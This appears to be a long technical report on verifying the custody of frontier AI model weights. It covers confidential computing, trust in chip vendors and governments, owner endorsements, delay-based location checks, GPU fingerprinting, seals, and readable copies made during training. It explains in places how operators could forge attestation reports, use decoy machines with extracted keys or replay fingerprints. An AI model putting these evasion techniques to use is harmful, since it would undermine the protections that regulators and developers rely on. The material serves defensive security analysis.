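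Google's own attestation would still be useful to the regulator because it commits the company to specific, dated statements about specific machines, which a whistleblower's documents or a surprise inspection could later prove false. A general assurance that the weights are secure is much harder to disprove. Attestation also makes it harder for a Google employee to steal the weights without the company's knowledge, but it would not reveal that Google itself had decided to deceive the regulator.

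### Orders from governments

A vendor that would never lie for a customer may still have to obey its government. In February 2016, an American judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the following month after finding another way into the phone. As a result, no higher court decided whether the government could force a company to sign code.

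A government could use a similar order, possibly a secret one, to make a chip vendor certify a key that isn't in a chip or sign firmware that reveals weights. Redford and Kuan's findings on AWS do not cover this possibility. They give no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS makes them by choice or under compulsion.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU designed to comply with American export limits. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors, and its chief security officer argued in a post a few days later that kill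 switches would help hackers.

Nobody outside NVIDIA can fully check its denial, because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues found registers they could not explain on the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20, but they did not claim to have found a backdoor. NVIDIA could support its denial by documenting those registers.

American proposals have made the denial harder to accept in Beijing. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks in AI chips subject to export controls. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025 that the government explore such checks. A location check is different from a backdoor that reads weights, but the Chinese government has reason to wonder whether vendors will also be asked to add other functions hidden from a chip's owner.

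Ansari describes proposals that go further, including one in which thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip would each check a signed licence before letting the chip compute. The public keys for checking licences would be fixed in the chip's read-only memory, so whoever held the matching private keys would decide how much computing the chip's owner could do. A foreign government would probably see this as remote control of its data centres.

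For similar reasons, China might reject attestation reports from an American developer. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Amazon are American companies, and the certificates trace back to keys that they hold. Washington would gain most from a false report when Beijing most needed an accurate one, for example under a treaty that required both sides to keep their strongest models in custody. The United States would presumably be just as unwilling to accept reports signed by Huawei. China would also have reason to avoid using NVIDIA's verification service for its own servers, since the service records which GPUs are running and from which addresses.

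Ansari argues that no chip can be completely tamper-proof against a state, so hardware for verifying treaties should aim for tamper evidence, making cheating likely to leave traces, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material do. But evidence of tampering with a finished chip does not reveal a weakness that the vendor built into it. The mechanisms that treaties would need most are also the least mature. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment.

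Allied governments have an easier problem, though they also depend on foreign vendors. Responding to a British government consultation, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) recommended research on attestation reports that work across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA hardware, to give the country's AI sector a unified root of trust. A common format would make it easier for Britain to run its own verifier, but would give it no control over how those companies issue certificates.

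### Spreading the trust

Several measures could reduce the outsider's dependence on any one company. Most work well against a developer acting alone, but a vendor that helps the developer is harder to guard against. For instance, the vendor could certify a key that the developer keeps on an unprotected machine.

Combining two vendors' hardware often makes matters worse. A server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs already contains hardware from two vendors, but each vouches for a different part, and the weights are readable in both. If the developer colludes with Intel, it can forge the VM's report and read the weights before they reach a perfectly genuine GPU. If it colludes with NVIDIA, a genuine VM will hand the weights to a fake GPU. Suppose each vendor has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the other. The chance that at least one is dishonest is

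1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

or about 2%, which is double the risk of relying on one vendor. The risk falls to 0.01% only if both vendors vouch for the same fact, so that both would have to lie. A separate security chip from another company could do this for the software that a machine loads at start-up, but it could not confirm that the machine's memory was protected. Whoever controls the server might also feed it false measurements.

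An independent verifier removes the need to trust the developer's or cloud provider's checking. The AI developer Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority for its Model Vault Encrypted service, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the customer's software refuses to connect unless the check succeeds. Cohere names both Intel and AMD processors as examples of the underlying hardware. With an AMD processor, Intel would be checking a competitor's chip, which separates roles better than checking its own. A regulator could also run the checks itself. However, any verifier will accept a false certificate that the chip vendor has properly signed, so independence does not protect against collusion.

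Open designs let outsiders inspect the root of trust, the component that everything else depends on. Two projects publish such designs: OpenTitan, which Google started with partners, and Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Ansari reports that researchers recommend both for a processor that would enforce limits on AI chips. Publishing a design makes accidental flaws like AMD's easier to find, since any cryptographer reading it could have objected to CMAC. A dishonest vendor could still manufacture something different. Cutting open sample chips to compare them with the design would be slow, expensive and hard to do for the most advanced chips. Even if the samples matched, the vendor would still issue the certificates.

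Key ceremonies address the certificates. In a ceremony, witnesses watch the creation or use of a root key, and several people must cooperate to use it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has held filmed ceremonies since 2010 for the key that protects domain names, with participants from several countries. If a chip vendor's root key needed any five of seven holders, a government with power over four of them could not force a signature. (It could block one with three.)

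But a root key signs very little directly. NVIDIA's root key is at the top of a certificate chain, and an intermediate key further down signs each new GPU's certificate. A vendor has to use that intermediate key constantly during production, so it cannot gather seven witnesses each time. A colluding vendor could use it to sign a false device certificate without using the root key.

A public log of device certificates could help expose false ones issued by a vendor. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to catch false website certificates. If a verifier accepted only certificates in the log, a vendor would have to list each false one publicly. An inspector who found 10,000 processors in the developer's racks but 10,100 certificates in its attestation reports would have reason to investigate the extra 100.

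The vendor could get around the certificate log by keeping a copy of the secret it burned into a real chip and giving that copy to the developer. The log would then show one certificate for one chip, although two machines could sign with the chip's key. To prevent this, the chip would have to generate its own secret and never reveal it, and outsiders would need to confirm that it worked that way.

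## Tying attested chips to known, guarded places

An honest vendor's certificate shows that a key belongs to a real processor, and it stays valid wherever someone takes that processor. The attacks on the memory bus require opening the server, so an outsider also needs to know where the server is and who has physical access to it, neither of which an attestation report shows.

### Endorsements signed by the owner

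The simplest way to show who owns an attested processor is for the owner of a data centre to sign a list of its processors. Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). When a provider installs a server, the machine generates an identifier, which the hardware includes in every quote. The provider signs a statement that this identifier belongs to a named owner. A verifier looks for a signed statement with the same identifier as the quote, and a match shows whose machine produced it.

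*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies Intel's format for platform ownership endorsements. Owners, cloud providers or fleet managers, rather than Intel, sign these endorsements. The signer can be someone other than the owner, so an auditor could in principle sign for a developer's servers.

A POE statement names the owner but gives no address. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes the obvious way to cheat: the operator takes an endorsed server out of the building, and the server keeps passing until the statement expires or the provider updates its inventory, which could take years. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes because the format has no built-in way to revoke a statement, but Intel's tool for producing the statements sets a five-year lifetime by default. With that default, if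 an operator sold a server three months after endorsing it, the buyer could use the endorsement for another 57 months.

A factory reset gives an Intel server a new identifier, which helps if someone has stolen its signing key. After the reset, the owner signs a new statement, and forged quotes with the old identifier don't match the new statement. But the thief may have kept a copy of the old statement, so the verifier should accept only statements on the owner's current list.

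Cloud providers also offer ways to check that a machine is theirs. According to Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, Google now has a public registry where anyone can look up the platform identifier from a TDX quote and see whether the machine is Google's. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro already include the provider's signature in their attestation evidence. Secret Network, one of the blockchains that TEE.fail broke, uses Azure's signature to let computers hosted on Azure join without manual approval. Other computers need a place on an approved list or a vote.

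POE does not cover the hypervisor, which a hostile operator might modify to spy on a VM. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol that aims to cover the hypervisor by using two roots of trust, one from the chip vendor and one from the data centre's owner. The owner's evidence comes from the server's security chip, the TPM. The TPM and the confidential VM's registers record some of the same measurements, and the verifier checks that they agree. The VM also contains a hash of the TPM's signing key, which lets the verifier detect a report taken from another machine. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that DCEA takes more work to integrate than POE. DCEA still relies on the provider to guard the building and issue certificates honestly.

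### The Proof of Cloud registry

An owner's signature is little use to an outsider who distrusts the owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which began in 2025, instead keeps a database that several organisations vouch for together. Most of its members work on blockchains or TEEs. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced that they were taking part when they responded to TEE.fail. zkVerify (2025), which joined in December, describes a shared public registry that links hardware identities to verified facilities.

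To enrol a chip, human witnesses first confirm that a particular provider controls it. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, a group of independent alliance members must then all approve the machine. A user who receives an attestation quote can submit it to the alliance's website for checking.

The alliance's specification has three levels. Level 1 is the witnesses' visit, Level 2 adds DCEA's comparison of measurements, and Level 3 adds continuous monitoring. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026) reports that only Level 1 was in operation and that the public could not search the registry itself.

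A Level 1 entry records one visit. If the operator moves the processor the next day, its quotes look the same as before, and it presumably keeps passing checks until members hear of the move and withdraw the entry. A dishonest operator could also extract the signing key before putting the processor in a guarded rack for the witnesses. Every report forged with that key would then match a valid registry entry. On Intel servers, witnesses could prevent this by watching a factory reset before they record the identifier.

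Visits are also slow. If a witness needed ten minutes for each processor, checking a fleet of 10,000 would take about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks. Visits are manageable for a blockchain with a few hundred computers, but a developer with a large fleet would need a team of witnesses, and more visits whenever it replaced hardware.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A verifier can check a machine's location without visiting by timing its answers. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the signals travel through fibre, the machine's distance from the verifier is therefore at most

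½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

If a verifier gets an answer 2 milliseconds after sending its request, the machine is within about 200 kilometres of the verifier. Radio signals through air travel at nearly the full speed of light, so a verifier that suspects the operator of using a radio link should allow 300 kilometres. Verifiers in different cities can each draw such a circle, and the machine must be where all the circles overlap.

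Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, estimated the locations of rented GPU servers by timing answers from landmarks, which are computers at known places around the world. They discarded one of 169 landmarks because its answer was physically impossible for its registered location. The other 168 placed an NVIDIA B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The fastest answer took 0.79 milliseconds, which means the server was within 79 kilometres of that landmark. For a V100 with no landmark so close, the result was 270 kilometres. An earlier attempt with only 30 landmarks could not rule out Reykjavik for a server that was supposedly in Sofia.

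The operator can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick answer is good evidence that something is nearby. A slow answer proves very little, because the chip could be almost anywhere, and the operator can also refuse to answer. These limits matter to governments that want to know whether exported chips have reached a forbidden country.

The usual way for an operator to cheat is to extract the chip's signing key, move the chip abroad and have an ordinary computer at the old address answer with the extracted key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes this as the main weakness of methods that rely on keys.

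Even if nobody has tampered with the check, its result is too coarse to show that weights are in a guarded place. A circle with a radius of 44 kilometres covers about 6,000 square kilometres, so the check cannot distinguish a guarded data centre from a warehouse in the next town. It works best as an inexpensive test of a registry entry. If a processor listed in Frankfurt cannot answer a verifier in Frankfurt within a few milliseconds, the verifier has a reason to send someone to inspect the site.

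### Recognising a GPU by its timing

A decoy would fail if the verifier could recognise the individual chip. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and some of these differences affect timing. A GPU has many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and data from its shared cache takes longer to reach some units than others.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports L2 cache fetch times for all 142 streaming multiprocessors of an L40 data-centre GPU. A fetch took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on the multiprocessor and the part of the cache. A second L40 had almost the same average (277.8 cycles against 277.5), but its pattern across the multiprocessors was different. The differences between the two patterns had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, while repeated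 measurements on one GPU varied by less than 0.01. A classifier told the two GPUs apart every time, and neither pattern changed after an hour at full load.

Alpay and Alpay measured five rented GPUs in a similar way and found that one GPU's pattern stayed stable for six hours under full load. Their identity test compared only an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with 170 and 188 units, so a verifier could tell them apart by counting units. Together, the two papers therefore show the method separating one pair of GPUs of the same model.

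A fixed pattern is also easy to replay. An operator can measure it once, move the GPU, and have a decoy send the stored numbers. Alpay and Alpay argue that a nearby proxy could not reproduce the real GPU's pattern, but that holds only if the operator has not recorded the pattern.

Tee and Happel identify a GPU by a fingerprint that changes with every challenge. The GPU's units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The verifier sends a seed, a number that determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits. Before a GPU is sold, someone runs the program on it with many seeds and stores the results. The verifier later uses each seed only once, so old answers can't be reused.

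Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times per seed on each, using two seeds. They matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used two runs and kept the better match, every match was correct, although the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 98.5%. At that lower bound, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would produce 150 wrong matches in each round, and a larger fleet would contain more GPUs that resemble each other. Nobody has shown that these fingerprints survive shipping, power cuts or temperature changes, or that an operator cannot simulate them.

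The program's long run time is another problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who found a way to run it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres from the delay check. A program that took a few milliseconds would leave much less room for this but might give a noisier fingerprint.

The fingerprint does not depend on any vendor's key, so it would still work after an attack like TEE.fail. But it identifies only the GPU, while the bus attacks target the main processor, and it does not show whether the GPU is in confidential mode.

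### Seals and inspection visits

None of these checks would detect a technician who opens an enrolled server in the right building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so occasional visits are unlikely to catch someone carrying it out.

A tamper-evident enclosure is a case designed to show whether someone has opened it. An inspector closes the server inside, fits a seal with a pattern that is hard to copy, and photographs the seal to compare on the next visit. An intact, matching seal is evidence that nobody has touched the memory modules since it was fitted. But an operator might copy the seal, cut through an unsealed panel, or install a recording device before the inspector arrives to seal the case.

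Repairs make seals hard to use in practice. If 1% of 10,000 servers needed opening each month, an inspector would have to witness 100 repairs a month or accept explanations for 100 broken seals. Seals also reveal an intrusion only when someone checks them, so if inspectors come twice a year, a thief could have the weights for six months before anyone notices. Some hardware security modules erase their keys when someone opens them. A server enclosure could do the same, but a false alarm from its sensors would cause an outage.

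### RAND's secure inference data centres

Sealing thousands of ordinary servers is laborious, and a developer could instead design the whole building around protecting the model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such a facility for SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states. It has three main elements:

- The designers divide the facility into separate systems, so that a break-in to one does not give access to the others.
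- Data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, connect some of the systems. An attacker can't pull data back through a link that only goes in.
- The protocols between the systems are formally verified, which means that engineers have proved mathematically that the design meets its specification.

Each component has only the features it needs. RAND says developers could build such facilities now with proven technology, but it also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the evidence so far is a design.

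The facilities RAND describes have little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a public chatbot with millions of users and weekly updates.

Fixed software would make an outsider's checks easier, because the approved hash would stay the same for months. Restricted access would help less, since it keeps out inspectors as well as thieves unless the operator admits them. An inspector would also have to confirm that the builders followed the design, because one extra cable could bypass a diode. The facility still has to send out its answers, so limits on outgoing data would matter here too.

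### How much these checks restore

The demonstrated attacks let someone with a recording device forge reports. How much the checks help depends on whose server that person opened.

| Method | Thief who forges reports with their own server | Owner who opens an enrolled server | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's endorsement | Fails, since nobody endorsed the server | Goes unnoticed | The owner or cloud provider |
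| Witnessed registry | Fails, since the server is not listed | Goes unnoticed after the visit | The witnesses |
| Signal delay | Fails if the server is far away | Goes unnoticed | Whoever runs the landmarks |
| GPU fingerprint | Fails if the GPU is not enrolled | Goes unnoticed | Whoever recorded the fingerprints |
| Seals and visits | Fails if the verifier accepts only sealed servers | Leaves a trace, if the seal is good | The inspectors |

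Endorsements and registries cost little and restore most of the protection against theft that the attacks removed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that large cloud providers' buildings give real protection. Google's, for example, have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attack inside such a building would need several people to cooperate, and any of them might reveal it.

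A developer that owns its data centre is a harder case, because endorsing its own servers adds nothing to its word. Only the witnesses and seals help, and only if the outsider chooses them. A regulator could send inspectors to watch the factory reset, sign the endorsement themselves, seal the server and return without notice. That would provide fairly strong evidence about each sealed server, but would require a permanent inspection staff.

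Attestation was attractive partly because a chip's signature seemed to replace trust in people, but each of these methods again needs a person to vouch for something. Researchers hope to reduce that need with chips that regenerate their signing key from their own physical variations instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. One such project is a four-year programme, and none of the projects is close to production.

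## Copies of the weights outside trusted execution environments

Registries, seals and attestation reports cover machines that the developer has declared, and in practice mostly those that run inference for users. A frontier model's weights exist for months before the model is deployed, and the developer keeps copying them afterwards, often to machines where staff can read them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda based on consultations with more than 20 experts, observe that work on confidential computing has focused on inference, although training pipelines handle equally sensitive material.

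### Where readable copies arise

The table covers a model's weights from the first training step to retirement. Its last column draws on the measures Anthropic published in May 2025 for ASL-3, a security standard in its safety policy.

| Readable copy | Who needs it | Main obstacle to using a TEE | Anthropic's published measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and checkpoints of the training cluster | Training engineers | Slow links between servers, no profiling tools | Second person approves access |
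| Reinforcement learning workers | Post-training teams | Software that changes constantly | General access rules |
| Fine-tuned and quantized versions | Product teams | Many files, each needing a key and a record | General access rules |
| Interpretability and evaluation | Researchers | They have to look inside the model | General access rules |
| Backups and retired models | Operations staff | None, but someone has to guard the key | Restricted storage, secure destruction of media |
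| Cloud partners | Companies that resell the model | Uneven hardware support | Partners must apply equivalent controls |
| Customer sites | Customers whose data cannot leave | The customer can open the machines | Nothing specific |
| Outside evaluators | Testers, academics, early customers | They bring their own tools | Nothing specific |

During pretraining, the long first phase of training, thousands of GPUs hold parts of the weights and adjust them at every step. Machines often fail in a cluster of that size, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a file from which training can resume. A 90-day run that saved one every three hours would write 720 checkpoints. The first few would be almost useless to a thief, but one from the last week would contain most of the finished model.

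Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, copies the weights to more machines. Groups of machines called workers run the current model on practice tasks. A program grades the attempts, and other machines update the weights to favour better attempts. The workers then fetch the new weights before starting again, so each group always holds a recent, readable copy.

The developer then prepares versions of the model for use. Three fine-tuned versions, each at two levels of precision and for two kinds of chip, make twelve sets of files, and a conversion program has to read the weights to produce each set. This conversion is probably the easiest step to move into a TEE, because the program is short and rarely changes. Schnabl and colleagues' audit protocol already quantizes a model in a TEE.

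No program computes with backups, so the developer can keep them encrypted and guard the key. The developer also has good reasons to keep old versions. For example, Gekker and colleagues list returning to a known-safe checkpoint as a possible response to a security incident. The danger comes from forgotten copies. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists extra copies that nobody monitors among the ways thieves reach weights.

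### Who can read them

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, explains that collecting data and training a model take many teams, "which results in many people with access to the model weights." The company's first defence is least privilege, giving people access only if and for as long as they need it. A dedicated team monitors how they use it. Google DeepMind would in principle protect every stage from data to post-training, but it expects attackers to target the post-trained weights first.

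Anthropic employees who want access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) had recommended such a system for development, training, hosting and deployment, with nobody holding persistent access to critical systems. However, the company's 2025 policy defined a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. ASL-3 does not promise to stop these insiders, who could most easily make an undeclared copy. Anthropic also said it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

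These are the company's own statements, and other developers have published less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

### Copies held by other companies

Anthropic requires the companies that host Claude to use equivalent controls, including approval for access, audit logs and protection against insiders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a post there that he doubted this was enough. He inferred that the weights were in a large number of ordinary data centres, because Amazon and Google offer Claude in many regions and Microsoft had announced that it would offer it too. He argued that if an executive at one of these companies ordered it, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to a server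 and extract the weights. He put the chance that any of the three would try this within a year at about 6%.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to cloud environments without exception. Habryka understood Anthropic's interpretation of "insider" to cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he had expected 50 to 100. Another Anthropic employee did not think that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought that insiders at Anthropic outnumbered those elsewhere. The employee gave no count, so the only numbers in the exchange are Habryka's guesses. RAND's rules from SL3 upwards allow at most twenty people to make a full copy of the weights, which is a narrower group than everyone with access to a machine that runs the model.

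TEEs suit this situation well, since they were designed to keep out operators such as a cloud partner's staff. But Habryka's hypothetical team could also open the server and attach a recording device, an attack that chip manufacturers don't promise to stop. Some of the partners' fleets also run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and outsiders get less evidence about those chips than about NVIDIA's GPUs.

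A customer that installs the model on its own servers is in a similar position to a cloud partner, except that the developer has even less influence over the building. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret from the customer has few alternatives to a TEE. NVIDIA has published a reference design for this case, which uses attested key release and components from Canonical and Fortanix. The design is not evidence that a frontier developer delivers its models this way.

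*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) says that developers may also grant access to red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave), academic researchers and early customers, and that weights can leak from these groups. The leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND counts both fit this pattern. Meta's first Llama model spread publicly in 2023, about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive said in 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized version of an older model.

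Evaluators can send prompts to a model without having its weights, but they need the weights to fine-tune it or study its internals, unless the developer runs their programs for them. The Attestable Audits protocol would let them test a model without receiving its weights, but only with tests that run inside an enclave.

### Why training is slower in a TEE

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows AI jobs on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential AI, which sells software for such hardware. They ran each job with protection on and off, changing nothing else. Inference was about 1% to 3% slower with protection on when the software was well configured. Training took 10% to 13% longer, and 24% longer in a test that used 8-bit arithmetic, which they advise against for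 protected training. GPUs exchange results with one another much more during training, and the hardware must encrypt all of that traffic. At 13%, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days.

That might be an acceptable price for a very dangerous model, but the measurements cover one server and models with 41 and about 43 billion weights. A frontier training run needs thousands of servers, and confidential mode slows the links between servers much more than the links inside one. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly, using a method called GPUDirect RDMA, and passes the data to a card in the next server. Confidential mode blocks this. The data has to take a longer route:

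1. The first GPU encrypts the data and sends it to the main processor of its server.
2. That processor sends it over the network to the main processor of the second server.
3. The second processor encrypts it for its own GPU, which decrypts it.

Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted path between processor and GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second, and adding processor threads did not make it faster. If each GPU has a 400-gigabit network link, as is common in large clusters, it could exchange up to 50 gigabytes a second with other servers without protection, but only about a fifth of that with protection. They did not measure training across several servers, so their results can't be used to estimate how much longer a frontier run would take. That depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend waiting for one another. The Trusted I/O standards should eventually let GPUs and network cards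 exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and driver support was not yet available for the server they tested.

Speed is a smaller problem for reinforcement learning workers. Splitting a terabyte of new weights across eight GPUs gives each one 125 gigabytes, which takes 12.5 seconds to load over the encrypted path. Workers that fetched new weights every ten minutes would lose at most about 2% of their time, provided the network kept up. Their software is harder to deal with because engineers keep changing the practice tasks, the grading programs and the code that connects them to the model, and every change to the measured software produces a new hash that somebody has to review.

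### Debugging and research

TEEs are designed to hide what a program is doing, which engineers need to see when it fails or runs slowly. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs restrict precise timers and disable the profiling tools that show how long each step takes, because both could reveal secrets. Asad and Grunseid had to switch the GPU into debug mode for some runs to find out where time was being spent, and a careful verifier should refuse to send weights to a machine in that mode.

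Gekker and colleagues also describe several barriers that have little to do with speed. Developers have to manage keys for many machines and fit attestation into the systems that automatically build and release their software. They may also not know how to investigate a break-in on a machine whose memory they cannot inspect.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations, is the hardest case. Suppose a developer keeps the weights in a TEE and lets researchers ask only for activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. At many points the model multiplies a list of d activations by a matrix of weights, W. A researcher could record the numbers that go into one such matrix for d tokens, as the columns of a table X, and the numbers that come out, as the columns of Y. Then

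Y = WX, and therefore W = YX⁻¹

provided that no column of X is a combination of the others. If d is 10,000, a text of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, could in principle reveal the whole matrix. Real activations are often similar to one another, so the researcher would probably need more text, and rounding would make the result approximate. A model can tolerate some rounding of its weights, though, so an approximate copy might still be useful. The program in the TEE could ration such requests or return only summaries, but it would then get in the way of legitimate research.

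Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention an alternative to training inside a TEE, in which the developer secures the training machines as well as possible and destroys the readable weights as soon as it has an encrypted version. This needs no new hardware, but they describe it for models whose training is finished. Developers often keep fine-tuning and studying a model after release, and they would have to do that work from the encrypted version, inside TEEs.

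### What a report about one copy leaves open

An attestation report depends only on the state of the machine that produces it, so it cannot show whether another copy of the weights exists elsewhere. If two developers each had 10,000 attested servers, and one had no other copy of its weights while a researcher at the other had also saved them unencrypted on an office disk, both developers' servers would produce equally valid reports with the same measurements. An outsider who collected every report from both companies could not tell from them which company had the disk.

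An outsider can infer the custody claim from reports on 10,000 machines only if they also know that those machines hold every readable copy of the weights. Attestation reports cannot establish this, even with better hardware, because the chip that signs a report has no information about copies elsewhere.

A small calculation shows how much attestation can contribute. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that the serving fleet is properly protected and, independently, an 80% chance that no readable copy exists outside declared environments. The custody claim is then true with probability

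0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Perfect attestation of the fleet would raise the first number to 100% and the result to 80%. Only evidence about the other copies could raise the result further.

Treating the two chances as independent may slightly understate the value of attestation as evidence. A company that attests 10,000 servers probably also protects its checkpoints better than a company that attests none. But this is evidence of good habits, and a developer that wanted to mislead a regulator would also have reason to attest its servers.

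Other safeguards have the same limitation. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* notes that limits on outgoing data protect weights only if they cover every output connection from every location where the weights are stored. Under a treaty, inspectors checking how countries use their models would have to monitor every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes confining the weights to a few physical locations, with security that another party can verify.

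### Why protecting the serving fleet still helps

Someone who wants to prevent theft can reasonably reply that a defence doesn't have to cover everything to be worthwhile. The serving fleet takes requests from the public, stands partly in other companies' buildings and holds many complete copies of the finished weights. Moving it into TEEs would put those copies out of reach of a great many administrators, and of hackers who get administrator rights. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their security priorities. (Some of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers.)

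Suppose that 80% of the risk of theft comes from the serving fleet and that TEEs would stop nine out of ten thefts there. The remaining risk would be

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28

or 28% of the original. This assumes that a thief who fails at the serving fleet gives up. A dishonest technician at a cloud provider would probably have to, because he has no way into the developer's research cluster. An intelligence service would try the research cluster next, and if it found an easy way in, the TEEs would have cost it only some time. So the benefit is large against opportunists and may be small against the attackers that RAND's highest levels have in mind.

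The developer can also concentrate its other defences on the copies that remain. Anthropic has begun limiting how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, and expects the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would be very unlikely to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. At 10 gigabytes a day, for example, copying a 500-gigabyte file would take 50 days. Such a limit is easier to set on a research cluster with a few hundred users than on servers that answer millions of people. In 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

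Attestation is less useful to an outsider who distrusts the developer. If it already covered the serving fleet, inspectors could still concentrate on the training cluster, research machines and backup stores, but only on those the developer had disclosed.

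## Evidence that could limit undeclared copies

No cryptographic test, whether a hash or an attestation report, can prove that nobody copied the weights. An outsider can still look for evidence that a copy would have been hard to make, or that somebody would probably have noticed it.

### Keeping the weights encrypted from the first training step

If the weights never exist in readable form outside protected hardware, nobody can make a readable copy without defeating that hardware or its software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach confidential training. They leave its design out of their paper, but their scheme for inference suggests how it could work:

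1. A TEE generates an encryption key and the random numbers that the untrained model starts from. It shares the key only with other TEEs that pass attestation.
2. The GPUs train the model in confidential mode, and the servers encrypt everything they send one another.
3. Each time the software saves a checkpoint, a TEE encrypts the file and logs its hash next to the hash of the previous checkpoint.
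4. At the end of training, a TEE logs the hash of the finished weights and passes the key to a key broker that runs in another TEE.

An outsider could follow the chain of hashes from the random initial weights to the model that customers use. If every link has a valid attestation report and the reviewed training program cannot export the weights, no readable copy should ever have left the protected machines. This would be direct evidence about the model's whole history, which none of the other methods can give.

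The evidence is weaker if the outsider suspects the developer. A developer that owns the servers could extract the key with a recording device on the memory bus. It also has the training code and data, so it could train a second model on ordinary machines. The second model's weights would differ slightly, so the custody claim about the first would still be true even though an equally capable model was unprotected. But a second run would cost about as much as the first, so a developer is unlikely to do this just for convenience.

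Confidential training of a frontier model still seems to be only a proposal. Asad and Grunseid's tests showed that protected training works on one server with eight GPUs, but a frontier run needs thousands of servers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security plans, lists the company's candidates for ambitious projects in February 2026, including a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model research and development. In April it started work on two other candidates, a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a way to check which weights produced a given output.

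### Destroying the readable copies

The weaker option is to train on ordinary machines and destroy every readable copy once the weights are encrypted. A developer could do this today and invite an outsider to watch.

How to destroy a copy depends on where it is stored. Memory loses its contents soon after it loses power. Flash drives are harder to erase because they keep spare cells and move data around internally, so overwriting a file can leave old fragments behind. A witness can watch a shredder destroy the drives and compare their serial numbers with purchase records. If the developer encrypted its checkpoints, it can instead destroy the key, which makes every copy of those files unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But a witness can't tell whether someone wrote down the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

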